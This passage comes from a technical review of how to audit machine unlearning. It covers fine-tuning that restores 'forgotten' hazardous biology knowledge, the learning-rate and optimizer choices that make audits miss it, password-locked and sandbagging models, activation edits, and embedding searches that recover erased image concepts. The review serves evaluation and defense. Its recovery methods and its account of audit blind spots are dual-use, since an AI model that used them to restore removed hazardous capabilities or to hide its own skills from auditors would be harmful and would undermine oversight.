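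| Unlearning method | Forgotten biology | Neighboring biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 69.8% | 77.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 60.0% → 77.5% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 47.5% → 77.5% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| RSV | 70.5% → 70.5% | 77.5% → 80.0% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

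With RMU and its adaptive variant, the forgotten and the harmless biology came back together. The unlearning seems to have disturbed the model's handling of biology as a whole, and the fine-tuning reversed that. (The scores for neighboring biology move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only about 40 questions, so small differences there mean little.)

Repair could mislead an auditor in two ways. First, restored knowledge of ordinary biology can help a model rule out wrong answers about hazardous biology, so some of the gain might not come from the forgotten material. This effect is probably too small to explain a score of 69%, since one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scores around 41%. Second, changing the weights can fix a disturbance that no prompt can, in which case the recovery overstates what users could bring out with prompts.

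The RSV row is a useful control because RSV had barely changed the model. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 30% of the forgotten-biology questions wrong, and training on the 50 documents didn't improve its score. The documents therefore contained few of the missing answers or didn't teach them effectively, so the RMU model probably didn't learn 36 points' worth of answers from them.

Ataee and Triantafillou are more concerned about the opposite mistake. The gradient-ascent model recovered nothing and so looks highly resistant, but it had collapsed. Its general-knowledge score is close to chance, and the fine-tuning was too light to restore it. RSV also shows no recovery, because there was nothing to recover. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, ten of eleven methods left the biology score at about 83%, slightly above the original's. An auditor also needs the scores before fine-tuning and the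 general-knowledge scores, because the rise in score alone can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that never unlearned or one that has lost the knowledge.

TRIAGE itself tries to detect collapse from inside the model. For each weight i, it calculates

F_i = average over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

where L is the model's prediction loss. F_i measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight. The method then compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning. RMU shifted them by 7.1% on the forgotten material and 0.2% on Wikipedia text, while gradient ascent shifted them by 4.2% and 15.3%. A large shift on ordinary text is a warning that the model may have collapsed. Across eleven unlearned models, the shift on forgotten material also had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how much accuracy the fine-tuning recovered. For spotting collapse, however, an ordinary general-knowledge test already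 identifies the same models and is easier to interpret.

### Fine-tuning that is too weak

Many audits fine-tune with a single recipe, and a poor choice of settings can make hidden knowledge look absent. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is especially important. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted the steps that various models needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology, with a limit of about 510. If a model never got there, the table gives its final score:

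| Model | Starting score | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% at limit | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% at limit | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% at limit | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | not tested | not tested | 48% at limit | 126 |

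An auditor who used only the lowest learning rate would conclude that TAR had almost eliminated the knowledge. At a rate five times as high, the TAR model passed 60% after about 126 steps. Rosati and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods this way, and each was undone within 66 steps at the learning rate that worked best against it. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and raised the model's accuracy to that of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

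The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also produce a false negative. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the ELM model with Muon, a newer optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the model's score was still only 29% after 765 steps. With AdamW, the standard optimizer, it had passed 60% in about 25 steps at the same rate. With Muon at a higher rate, it passed 60% after about 316 steps. Reusing AdamW's learning rate for Muon would therefore have made the capability seem to be gone when it was not.

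Recovery also depends on the form of the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from full papers, and fine-tuned each on both kinds of text. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same form as the unlearning data. An outside auditor may not know which form the developer used, and so should try several. Deeb and Roger found that training on the question, the answer letter and the answer text together recovered more than training on the letter alone.

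The scoring method can affect how much accuracy fine-tuning appears to recover. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models regained their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but recovered less when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The gap was especially clear for NPO.

### Relearning cost and models that never knew

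Researchers often measure how much knowledge unlearning removed by counting the steps or examples needed to relearn it. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no natural baseline. If a capability returns after 100 steps, an auditor can't tell whether that is fast or slow without knowing how long a model with no prior knowledge would take to learn it.

Models trained on filtered data can provide this baseline, because they come much closer to truly lacking the capability than unlearned models do. O'Brien and colleagues reported that theirs resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on the subject. In Rosati and colleagues' tests at a learning rate of 0.00001, one of these models still scored 48% after 510 steps, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. The unlearned models passed 60% within 70 steps at the same learning rate, much like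 the original Llama, which took 20.

The contrast is smaller at the highest rate, where the filtered model passed 60% in about 126 steps. So a model can reach that score fairly quickly without having learned the material beforehand. A recovery that takes well over 100 steps at this rate is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, but ELM's recovery in 20 steps is still strong evidence. These results don't contradict the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues report, because step counts depend on the learning rate, batch size and training text, which can differ between studies.

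An auditor can combine the baselines into one number:

Relative cost = (t_U − t_O) / (t_R − t_O)

Here t_U, t_O and t_R are the numbers of steps that the unlearned, original and reference models need to reach the same score. A value near 0 means the unlearned model relearns as fast as the original, and a value near 1 means it relearns as slowly as the reference. With the filtered model as the reference, ELM scores 0.09 and TAR scores 0.48 at the highest learning rate, but TAR scores below 0.1 at a rate of 0.00001. These figures are rough because the filtered model has a different architecture from Llama, and a careful audit would compare the filtered model with its own unfiltered counterpart. They still show that a value measured at one learning rate can be very misleading.

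A high relearning cost can also come from something that has nothing to do with knowledge. For plain gradient descent, Rosati and colleagues give this bound on the number of steps k:

k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

- L measures how sharply the loss curves.
- ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to weights that solve the task.
- ε is how close to a solution the training has to get.

Knowledge that is still in the model should shorten the distance. But a developer can force training to take smaller steps by increasing L, without removing the knowledge.

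Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef, a method for preventing recovery by fine-tuning. It greatly enlarges the strongest effects of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model gives practically the same answers as before. They applied it to the ELM model with a multiplier of 10,000. Fine-tuning with AdamW then broke the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates they tried, and its biology score never rose above chance. Muon was the most effective of three alternative optimizers against SpecDef, but it also failed when the multiplier was raised to 100,000.

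This would be one of the best results of 2026 if judged by how much fine-tuning relearning takes, but the model still contains the biology knowledge that ELM failed to remove, which fine-tuning recovered in about 23 steps without SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows how the method works can restore normal training by enlarging the model, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of defenses that slow training down. They see such defenses as useful against accidental misuse, but not against a determined attacker.

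They also tried SpecDef on an image generator from which ESD had erased nudity. Before any fine-tuning, a detector counted 59 instances of nudity in 205 pictures. After fine-tuning, it counted 311 in pictures from the unprotected model and none in those from the model protected by SpecDef. Zero is below the count before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably ruined the protected model's ability to draw. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the concept was still in its weights.

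## Testing the audit on models whose contents are known

A fine-tuning run that recovers nothing may mean that the capability is absent or that the run missed it. An auditor can estimate how often a method misses by trying it on models whose contents they know, as a laboratory checks a medical test on samples from people with and without the disease. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the audit detects, and specificity is the share of models without it that the audit clears. The forced-answer audit drew correct answers about the fictitious authors in TOFU from models that had never been trained on them, so its specificity was close to zero.

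Sensitivity determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose developers have tried to remove a capability from 200 models and succeeded with 100. A search with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity clears 95 of the successes and 5 of the failures, so a model it clears has a 95% chance of lacking the capability. A search with 30% sensitivity and the same specificity clears the same 95 successes but also 70 of the failures, so the chance is only 58%. In general,

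odds of absence after a clean result = odds before × specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

A clean result from the sensitive search multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by 19, and one from the insensitive search multiplies them by about 1.4. The resulting probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one unlearning attempt in five succeeds, a clean result means an 83% chance of absence with the sensitive search and 25% with the insensitive one. A hit from the insensitive search is still informative. In the first example, it would catch 30 of the failures and wrongly flag 5 of the successes, so a flagged model has an 86% chance of having the capability.

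### Password-locked models

To measure an audit's sensitivity, an auditor needs models that are known to have a skill but don't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). By their definition, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. A capability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it.

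The researchers trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. They then tried to recover the skill without the password in four areas: programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| What the auditor trains the model on | How much of the locked skill returned |
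|---|---|
| High-quality answers | Nearly all, except for code faults; often most of it after one example, but MMLU took a few hundred |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B | More than the weaker model's own skill, but often far from all |
| High-quality answers from one subject | Usually as much as with all subjects, though MMLU results varied |
| The model's own attempts, graded right or wrong | Most of it for programming and code faults; much less for mathematics |

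The last method, reinforcement learning, needs some good attempts to reward. The locked model rarely produced any because it was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics. Prompting with a few correct examples was sometimes not enough on MMLU, where the lock's training had included prompts of this kind.

Later comparisons have tested edits to a model's activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found the direction in which a model's activations differed between its locked and unlocked states. At a few layers, they then set the locked model's activations along that direction to their unlocked value. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning did about as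 well, while adding random noise failed on every model. Editing the activations also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models that another team had locked, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

These figures overstate what an auditor could achieve, because Le and colleagues used the password to record the unlocked state of the eleven models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an auditor who has the password doesn't need an elicitation method. That study instead writes the start of the model's reply, which recovers part of the skill, and uses the resulting state in place of the unlocked one.

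No one seems to have published a sensitivity figure for soft-prompt search on password-locked models. These models would make a good test because the password guarantees that at least one input brings the skill back, so any search that fails has missed something. The nearest result comes from Nordby, who used a soft prompt to reverse the chat fine-tuning of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can hardly hide a capability from a search that uses gradients too. But he concedes that soft-prompt optimization might also fail on a model that could hold back a skill throughout its training. The experiment doesn't test that possibility, because TinyLlama was not hiding anything.

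Ordinary prompting can lead auditors to miss a model that is hiding its skills or to suspect an honest one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looking for deliberately underperforming models expected varied prompts to raise those models' scores the most, but one model that was hiding its skills gained less than two honest models did.

### Locks and failed unlearning

An important similarity between password locks and failed unlearning is that a little training on some of the hidden material tends to bring back the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this even when they gave each subject its own password, and Deeb and Roger saw it with unlearned facts.

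Other features make a lock easier to undo. The researchers had often trained the strong model specifically for the task, so the good answers may have stayed unusually easy to elicit. The locks were also added by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. In an experiment with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock had been part of the original training. In two of the four main tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any change to the model can loosen such a lock.

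When Le and colleagues gradually moved a password-locked model's activations from the locked to the unlocked value, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then jumped. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked the model on WMDP questions. But the direction for a password-locked model was almost unrelated to the direction for a model prompted to answer badly, and neither direction unlocked the other kind of model.

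The activation edit failed completely on models that had representation rerouting added on top of the password lock. Representation rerouting is an unlearning method that Che and colleagues' tampering attacks had largely undone. An activation edit can therefore have almost perfect sensitivity to password locks and none to a model treated with an actual unlearning method, so an auditor can't assume that a sensitivity measured on one applies to the other.

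Failed unlearning may leave knowledge in the weights that no input can bring out, but the hidden skill in a password-locked model can always be brought out with the password. Password-locked models are therefore natural controls for input searches, though Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to protect theirs against jailbreaks. Controls for fine-tuning audits should come from models that have been through unlearning.

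### Invented facts and retrained references

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, from July 2026, has the most complete set of controls. The researchers made up facts about nonexistent subjects and trained small models on four facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with Wikipedia text, to produce what they call the injected model. They trained a reference model the same way but left out the four facts to forget. They repeated this for nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each model, for a total of 45 combinations. The facts to keep are included so that a developer can't simply return to the checkpoint from before this training, since that would lose those facts too.

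From the injected models they produced 820 unlearned candidates, using gradient ascent, NPO and methods that try to restore the model's earlier behavior. They also wrote 16 similar facts that no model ever saw, called never-learned probes. Their screen computes, for each fact,

Δ = NLL_C − NLL₀

NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. C is the model under audit, and 0 is the base model before any of the facts were added. A rank test then checks whether Δ is lower for the forgotten facts than for the probes, which are facts the model never saw. If it is, the model still retains some information about the forgotten facts. General damage should raise the NLL for both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for forgetting.

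The facts appear in wording that neither the training nor the unlearning used. This proved essential, because the usual comparison with a reference model uses the trained wording, and the candidates that passed it had surprisal on reworded forgotten facts that was on average 2.82 nats too low. In most cases, methods such as gradient ascent and NPO had suppressed only the sentences they were trained on.

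The researchers then gave the screen models whose contents they knew, using a set of question templates they had kept sealed until then:

| Model | Are the facts still there? | Cells in which it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected model | Yes | 0 of 45 |
| Router that sends questions about forgotten subjects to the base model | Yes | 10 of 45 |
| Injected model with suppressed answer scores | Yes | 28 of 45 |
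| Reference model | No | 44 of 45 |

The audit caught the injected model in all 45 cells, but those cells come from only nine models. Nine independent successes would support a sensitivity of at least 72% with 95% confidence, compared with at least 94% for 45 independent successes. The injected model is also the easiest case because nobody has tried to hide its knowledge.

The router is harder to detect because it answers questions about the forgotten subjects exactly as the base model would, so Δ is zero for those facts. The injected model answers everything else, and training has changed the surprisal it assigns to the probes. The screen often detects this mismatch, which is useful, but detecting it does not reveal the facts themselves.

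Score suppression is a cruder method that subtracts 10 from the output scores of the correct answers' tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The screen only checks for too little surprise, so it often passes a model with too much. A further test, which compares the model's surprise with the reference's, caught most of these cases. In 12 of the 45 cells, however, the penalty happened to bring the surprise close to the reference's, and the model passed every test that only runs the model forward. Brief fine-tuning would probably expose the suppression, since the facts are intact. The researchers relate these failures to a general limit on what any finite set of questions can establish.

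How strongly a passed screen supports absence depends on how the knowledge might be hidden. If a model is equally likely to be a reference model or a router, passing the screen raises the chance of absence from 50% to 81%. If the alternative is instead a model with suppressed scores, the chance rises only to 61%.

### A certificate that rejects the right answer

The first attempt at a certificate added two fixed limits to the screen. The model's surprisal on the facts it should keep had to be at most 0.5 nats. After the model relearned the forgotten facts in a round-trip test, its predictions on other text had to be within 0.5 nats of the injected model's. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the requirements.

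Most models could not meet the limits however good the unlearning was, so the high failure rate does not show that unlearning had nearly always failed. The reference models passed in only 1 of 45 cells, a specificity of 2%. They met the first limit in 11 cells and the second in 7. Even the injected model, which had never unlearned anything, exceeded the first limit in 41 cells, because these small models had not memorized the facts well enough to meet it. When the researchers trained it again on facts it already knew, its predictions drifted past the second limit in 31 cells.

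They replaced the limits with tolerances based on how much reference models differ from one another. Three retrained references from the same family could differ by 0.82 to 2.92 nats on a fact, depending on the family. With these tolerances, 38 candidates in 15 cells qualified. This is a modest success, since 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which had the loosest tolerance because its references varied most. Only 4 candidates met the strictest family's tolerance.

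### Enough probes, and a third verdict

An early version of the screen used four probes instead of 16, and it excluded none of the 820 candidates. It couldn't have excluded any. With m forgotten facts and n probes, there are C(m + n, m) equally likely ways to rank them if the model treats both groups alike. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 divided by that number. When an auditor tests K candidates at significance level α and corrects for the number of tests, the screen can reject a model only if

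C(m + n, m) ≥ K / α

With 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the test needs at least 400 possible rankings. Four facts and four probes give only 70, so even a model with perfect recall of the facts would pass. Four facts and 16 probes give 4,845, and with these the screen excluded 498 candidates. Extra probes take little compute because the models only have to read them. An auditor testing a single model needs 20 rankings, which three facts and three probes provide, but meeting this minimum only makes rejection possible, and detecting faint traces of knowledge takes more.

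A test that can't reject anything should not count as a pass, so the procedure has a third verdict, "uncertified". It applies if there are too few probes, if no candidate meets the tolerances, or if the never-learned probes are a poor guide to what forgetting looks like.

TOFU is an example of the last problem. Its official reference model has a surprise of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten authors and about 8 on comparable new questions, because the retained authors are so similar that much about the forgotten ones is easy to guess. The screen therefore rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, and passing it would require more ignorance than even retraining produces. For such facts an auditor needs the reference model itself, though the researchers could estimate how guessable a fact was without one by giving the base model the relevant retained information in its prompt. In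 a controlled test, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

"Uncertified" leaves the odds of absence where they were. Applied to all 45 cells, the new tolerances produced this verdict in 30.

### Reading the model's internal states

Instead of searching for an input that brings out an answer, an auditor can check whether a model's activations still distinguish the forgotten material. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure how much the original and the unlearned model both reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let B and U be the two models' final-layer activations for the text. The residual knowledge is

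I = H(Y) − min over f, g of ½ · [H_f(Y | B) + H_g(Y | U)]

where f and g are simple classifiers that must give the same predictions. H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about Y, at most one bit, and the other two terms are the classifiers' remaining errors in bits. The result is high if both models' activations give the answer away in the same cases. Goel and colleagues report these values for TOFU, in bits:

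| Unlearning method | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The retrained models score close to zero, which is good evidence that the measure isn't just picking up differences in subject or style between the two groups of texts. The Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.55 on forget quality, TOFU's own statistic, and would have passed that test.

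Goel and colleagues also compared measured residual knowledge with the success of two attacks. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for an attack that removes a direction from the activations. For a standard membership-inference test, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a text was in its training data, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for the other attack. The residual-knowledge measure did better than this baseline in all six comparisons, but the paper describes the same figures both as correlations and as regression coefficients, so their exact size is somewhat uncertain.

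The estimate detects membership, which here means whether a question concerns a forgotten author. A model may distinguish such questions without being able to answer them, and some of the signal could even come from the unlearning itself. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is a reason to fail a model, but a low value isn't enough to pass it. RMU has the lowest values in the table, yet Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score with five harmless texts. They tested a different model and subject, but their result is a reason not to treat 0.08 bits as negligible.

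*The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026) tests for knowledge of a subject rather than membership. For each question, the researchers subtract the model's internal state for an anonymized version from that for the original. The differences should point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models, they scattered far more for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter. For each measure, the researchers chose the layer with the clearest separation, though a fixed layer 80% of the way through the network worked about as well.

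Scatter is much better at separating a famous subject from an invented one than at indicating how recoverable a suppressed subject is. Across about 45 unlearned models, more scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. For other attacks the relationship could reverse, so an auditor can't set a level of scatter at which a model passes.

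### Auditing the algorithm

All these tests judge a finished model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the procedure that produces it, by running it many times on forget sets they choose at random:

1. Take a pool of examples and pick half of them at random.
2. Train a model on that half together with the retain set, then unlearn the half.
3. Have an auditor who sees only the unlearned model guess which examples it had trained on and which it had never seen.
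4. Repeat with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

If unlearning is perfect, the guesses are right half the time on average. The auditor prepares by studying the confidence of models from earlier runs on examples of each kind, and may decline to guess when unsure. In the main image experiment, the pool had 4,500 pictures and the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, a measure of how far unlearned models can differ from retrained ones. For any set S of possible models,

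Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S]

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. At ε = 0 the distributions are identical, and at ε = 1 one kind of model can be up to 2.7 times as likely as the other to fall in S. These are the bounds for randomly chosen forget sets:

| Algorithm | Image classifier | Shakespeare text model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then retain-set training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
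| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Clipping and noise, with a proven guarantee | about 0 | not tested |

A guarantee with ε = 79.5 would be meaningless, since it allows a factor with 35 digits. The Hessian-based update has a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. The update had the worst result of all on images, so the audit showed that its guarantee no longer applied.

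Low bounds are harder to interpret. The clipping method's bound was about 0 even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Either the method works far better than its proof guarantees, or the auditor's guesses were too weak to detect the difference. On simple convex problems, the bounds came much closer to the guarantees, so weak guesses probably don't fully explain the low bounds.

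The audit takes a lot of computation. Each setting of the uncertified methods required 60 rounds of training and unlearning, 50 to prepare the auditor and 10 to test it. That is feasible for a small image classifier or a character-level text model, but not for a large language model. The results also depend heavily on the settings. One method alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training. Tripling the weight of the ascent and extending it from four passes over the data to seven cut the bound on Shakespeare from 13.15 to 0.17.

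## How much of the input space must be searched

No amount of computation would let an auditor try every input. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives 32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A program testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

The numbers are even larger for soft prompts. One input vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries. Suppose the auditor only wants to test enough vectors that every point in a ball of radius 1 is within half a unit of a tested one. Each test covers a ball of radius 1/2, which has (1/2)⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the larger ball's volume, so the auditor needs at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³³ tests.

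Searches still succeed, because many inputs have the same effect on a model and gradients lead a search toward the useful ones. Asking about Harry Potter in Russian was enough to bring back some of what one model had unlearned. But an auditor can't report that they have covered 1% of the input space, or any other meaningful share of it. Coverage needs a stated reference, which can take several forms:

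- **A distribution of inputs.** The auditor draws prompts at random from a stated source, such as paraphrases of the test questions, and estimates what share of that source brings the capability back.
- **A region.** The auditor tests inputs within a stated distance of a given one, such as all rewordings that change at most two words.
- **A search procedure.** The auditor fixes the algorithm, its settings and the way it picks starting points, and estimates how often a run succeeds.

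### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each restart of a search reaches an eliciting region, a part of the input space whose inputs bring the capability back, with probability p. If the restarts are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n misses, the auditor can rule out any p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

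or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Restarts, all clean | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Small audits rule out very little. The early GCG test of RMU's forerunner used one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Even if we treat these as two restarts of the same search, each try could still have had a 78% chance of success.

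The same formula works for prompts drawn at random. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers inputs that make up 0.1% of a test distribution. An evaluator needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

The meaning of p in the formula depends on the search method. With random prompts, p is the share of prompts that bring the capability back, while with a gradient search it is the share of starting points from which the search reaches an input that does so. Even a tiny region of such inputs can have a high p in a gradient search if gradients lead to it from far away.

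Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) report some measured values of p in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. For each Stable Diffusion model with a concept erased, they optimized 500 prompt embeddings with each of two objectives and generated one picture from each embedding. For Van Gogh's style, at least 91% of the pictures showed the style, whatever the erasure method, so a single restart would usually have been enough. For parachutes erased with a method called Scissorhands, only 4.8% of the pictures counted as hits with one objective and 1.2% with the other. At 1.2%, an auditor would need 249 restarts for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

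Those few hits may be weak evidence, however. The classifier already found a parachute in 2.2% of the pictures that the Scissorhands model made from a plain prompt for one. If false hits are that common, even a model that lacks the concept will rarely complete 299 runs without a hit. The auditor then has to compare the tested model's hit rate with a reference model's.

A search can often miss a capability that is certainly there, as happened with another of their models, which was erased with AdvUnlearn. This method changes only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into embeddings, and leaves the image-generating network unchanged. The search supplies embeddings directly to that network, so the original model's embedding for a parachute must still work. Yet the search succeeded in only 47% and 45% of runs with the two objectives, compared with 90% and 94% on a model erased with EraseDiff.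 Five restarts would give about a 95% chance of finding a working embedding, but an auditor who ran the search once could easily have cleared the model.

### What breaks the calculation

The restarts may not be independent. The soft-prompt search on the Harry Potter model began from a row of exclamation marks, and running it again from the same start with the same question and settings would essentially repeat the first run. Different starting points help, but other choices the runs share can still make them all fail.

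*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred about an AI agent from an all-zero test record. In one example, a single hidden variable determines whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The learning rate can play a similar role in an unlearning audit. Suppose the auditor uses one learning rate for all runs. It has a 10% chance of being suitable, and if it is, half the runs succeed, so the average success rate is 5%. If the runs were independent, the probability that all 299 fail would be about 2 in 10 million, but because they share a learning rate, it is at least 90%. Drawing a new learning rate for each run would solve this particular problem.

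Decisions made after seeing results can also invalidate the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require evaluators to fix the number of tests and the rule for passing before seeing any outcomes, or to calibrate the whole procedure separately. An auditor who explains away each hit and restarts the count will eventually get 299 clean runs from almost any model with a small p. A developer acting in good faith can produce the same effect by revising a model after each failure and resubmitting it. If ten successive versions all have p = 1%, the chance that at least one passes a test of 299 restarts is 40%.

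The most serious problem is a search that can't reach the capability at all. Its p is zero, so its clean record is accurate but doesn't show whether another search would succeed. Beerens and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to remove an image model's ability to generate churches, then compared several programs that build prompts from real tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk, an older program, produced churches in 1.4% of pictures, no better than the 1.6% without any attack. Their own program, RECORD, produced them in 57%. More runs of UnlearnDiffAtk would have measured its success rate more precisely, but that rate would still have badly understated the risk.

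A test distribution can go wrong in a similar way. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on a dataset with hardly any snow, then sold to someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Let ε be the share of problem inputs in testing and δ their share in use, and let L be the difference in average loss between problem inputs and others. After m random tests, any estimate of the model's risk has an expected error of at least

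(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

for either a safe model or an unsafe one. If problem inputs make up 0.01% of tests and half of real use, and L is 1, this comes to 0.11 even after 1,000 tests, on a scale where the true risk differs by at least 0.5 between the two models. More tests from the same distribution reduce the error slowly, while adding snow to the test data would fix it almost immediately.

### Wide regions or powerful inputs

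If the regions of input space that elicit an unlearned capability were wide, a modest number of random tests would find them. Beerens and colleagues searched for embeddings that restored Van Gogh's style in the ESD model from which it had been erased, starting from many different prompts. Some prompts contained the phrase "a painting in the style of van Gogh" padded with random characters, and others were random characters only. Near every starting region they sampled, they found an embedding that brought the style back. They concluded that erased models are vulnerable to small changes in the embedding almost everywhere.

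The map includes only successful searches, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. It also doesn't show that the eliciting regions are wide, because a search can reach very thin regions. For example, a flat sheet through the center of a ball in 4,096 dimensions has no thickness, yet about 80% of the points in the ball are closer to it than 2% of the ball's radius. Random sampling would never land exactly on the sheet, but a gradient search could reach it from almost anywhere in the ball with a small step.

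It is also unclear whether the map shows anything specific to Van Gogh. A prompt embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 59,000 numbers, and the search adjusted them using 100 pictures that the original model had made from the Van Gogh prompt. One of the two objectives also used the original model's predictions directly. With this much freedom and information, an optimizer might find an embedding for the style near any starting point, even in a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings. Beerens and colleagues also ran the search on the original model and saw no difference in how the starting points clustered, but that model can already produce the style, so a comparison with a model trained without it is still missing.

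The search mostly failed to get pictures of parachutes from a model unlearned with Scissorhands, so optimized embeddings evidently can't make every network produce every picture. But Scissorhands also damages picture quality more than the other methods do, which may be why the search failed.

Research on language models suggests that inputs can have a powerful effect. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 Large. The prompts were trained with a penalty for straying from the embeddings of an unrelated text, using 62 such texts (32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences). On average, the soft prompts lost less than 2% of their accuracy, and rounding each vector to the nearest token recovered at least 94% of the unrelated text on most tasks. So there was a prompt that solved the task close to almost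 every text they tried, as in the Van Gogh map, although the model had not undergone unlearning. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four tokens, the search could not find prompts that stayed close to the text and kept their accuracy.

*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* maps the vectors that make a model output a particular text. With two trained vectors, a frozen model could produce hundreds of tokens in a single pass, and the vectors that worked for the same text formed a localized, connected region. An auditor could move from one solution to another along a smooth curve and still get the text. However, the models reproduced other natural texts just as well as texts they had generated themselves, so a connected region is not evidence that the model had memorized the text.

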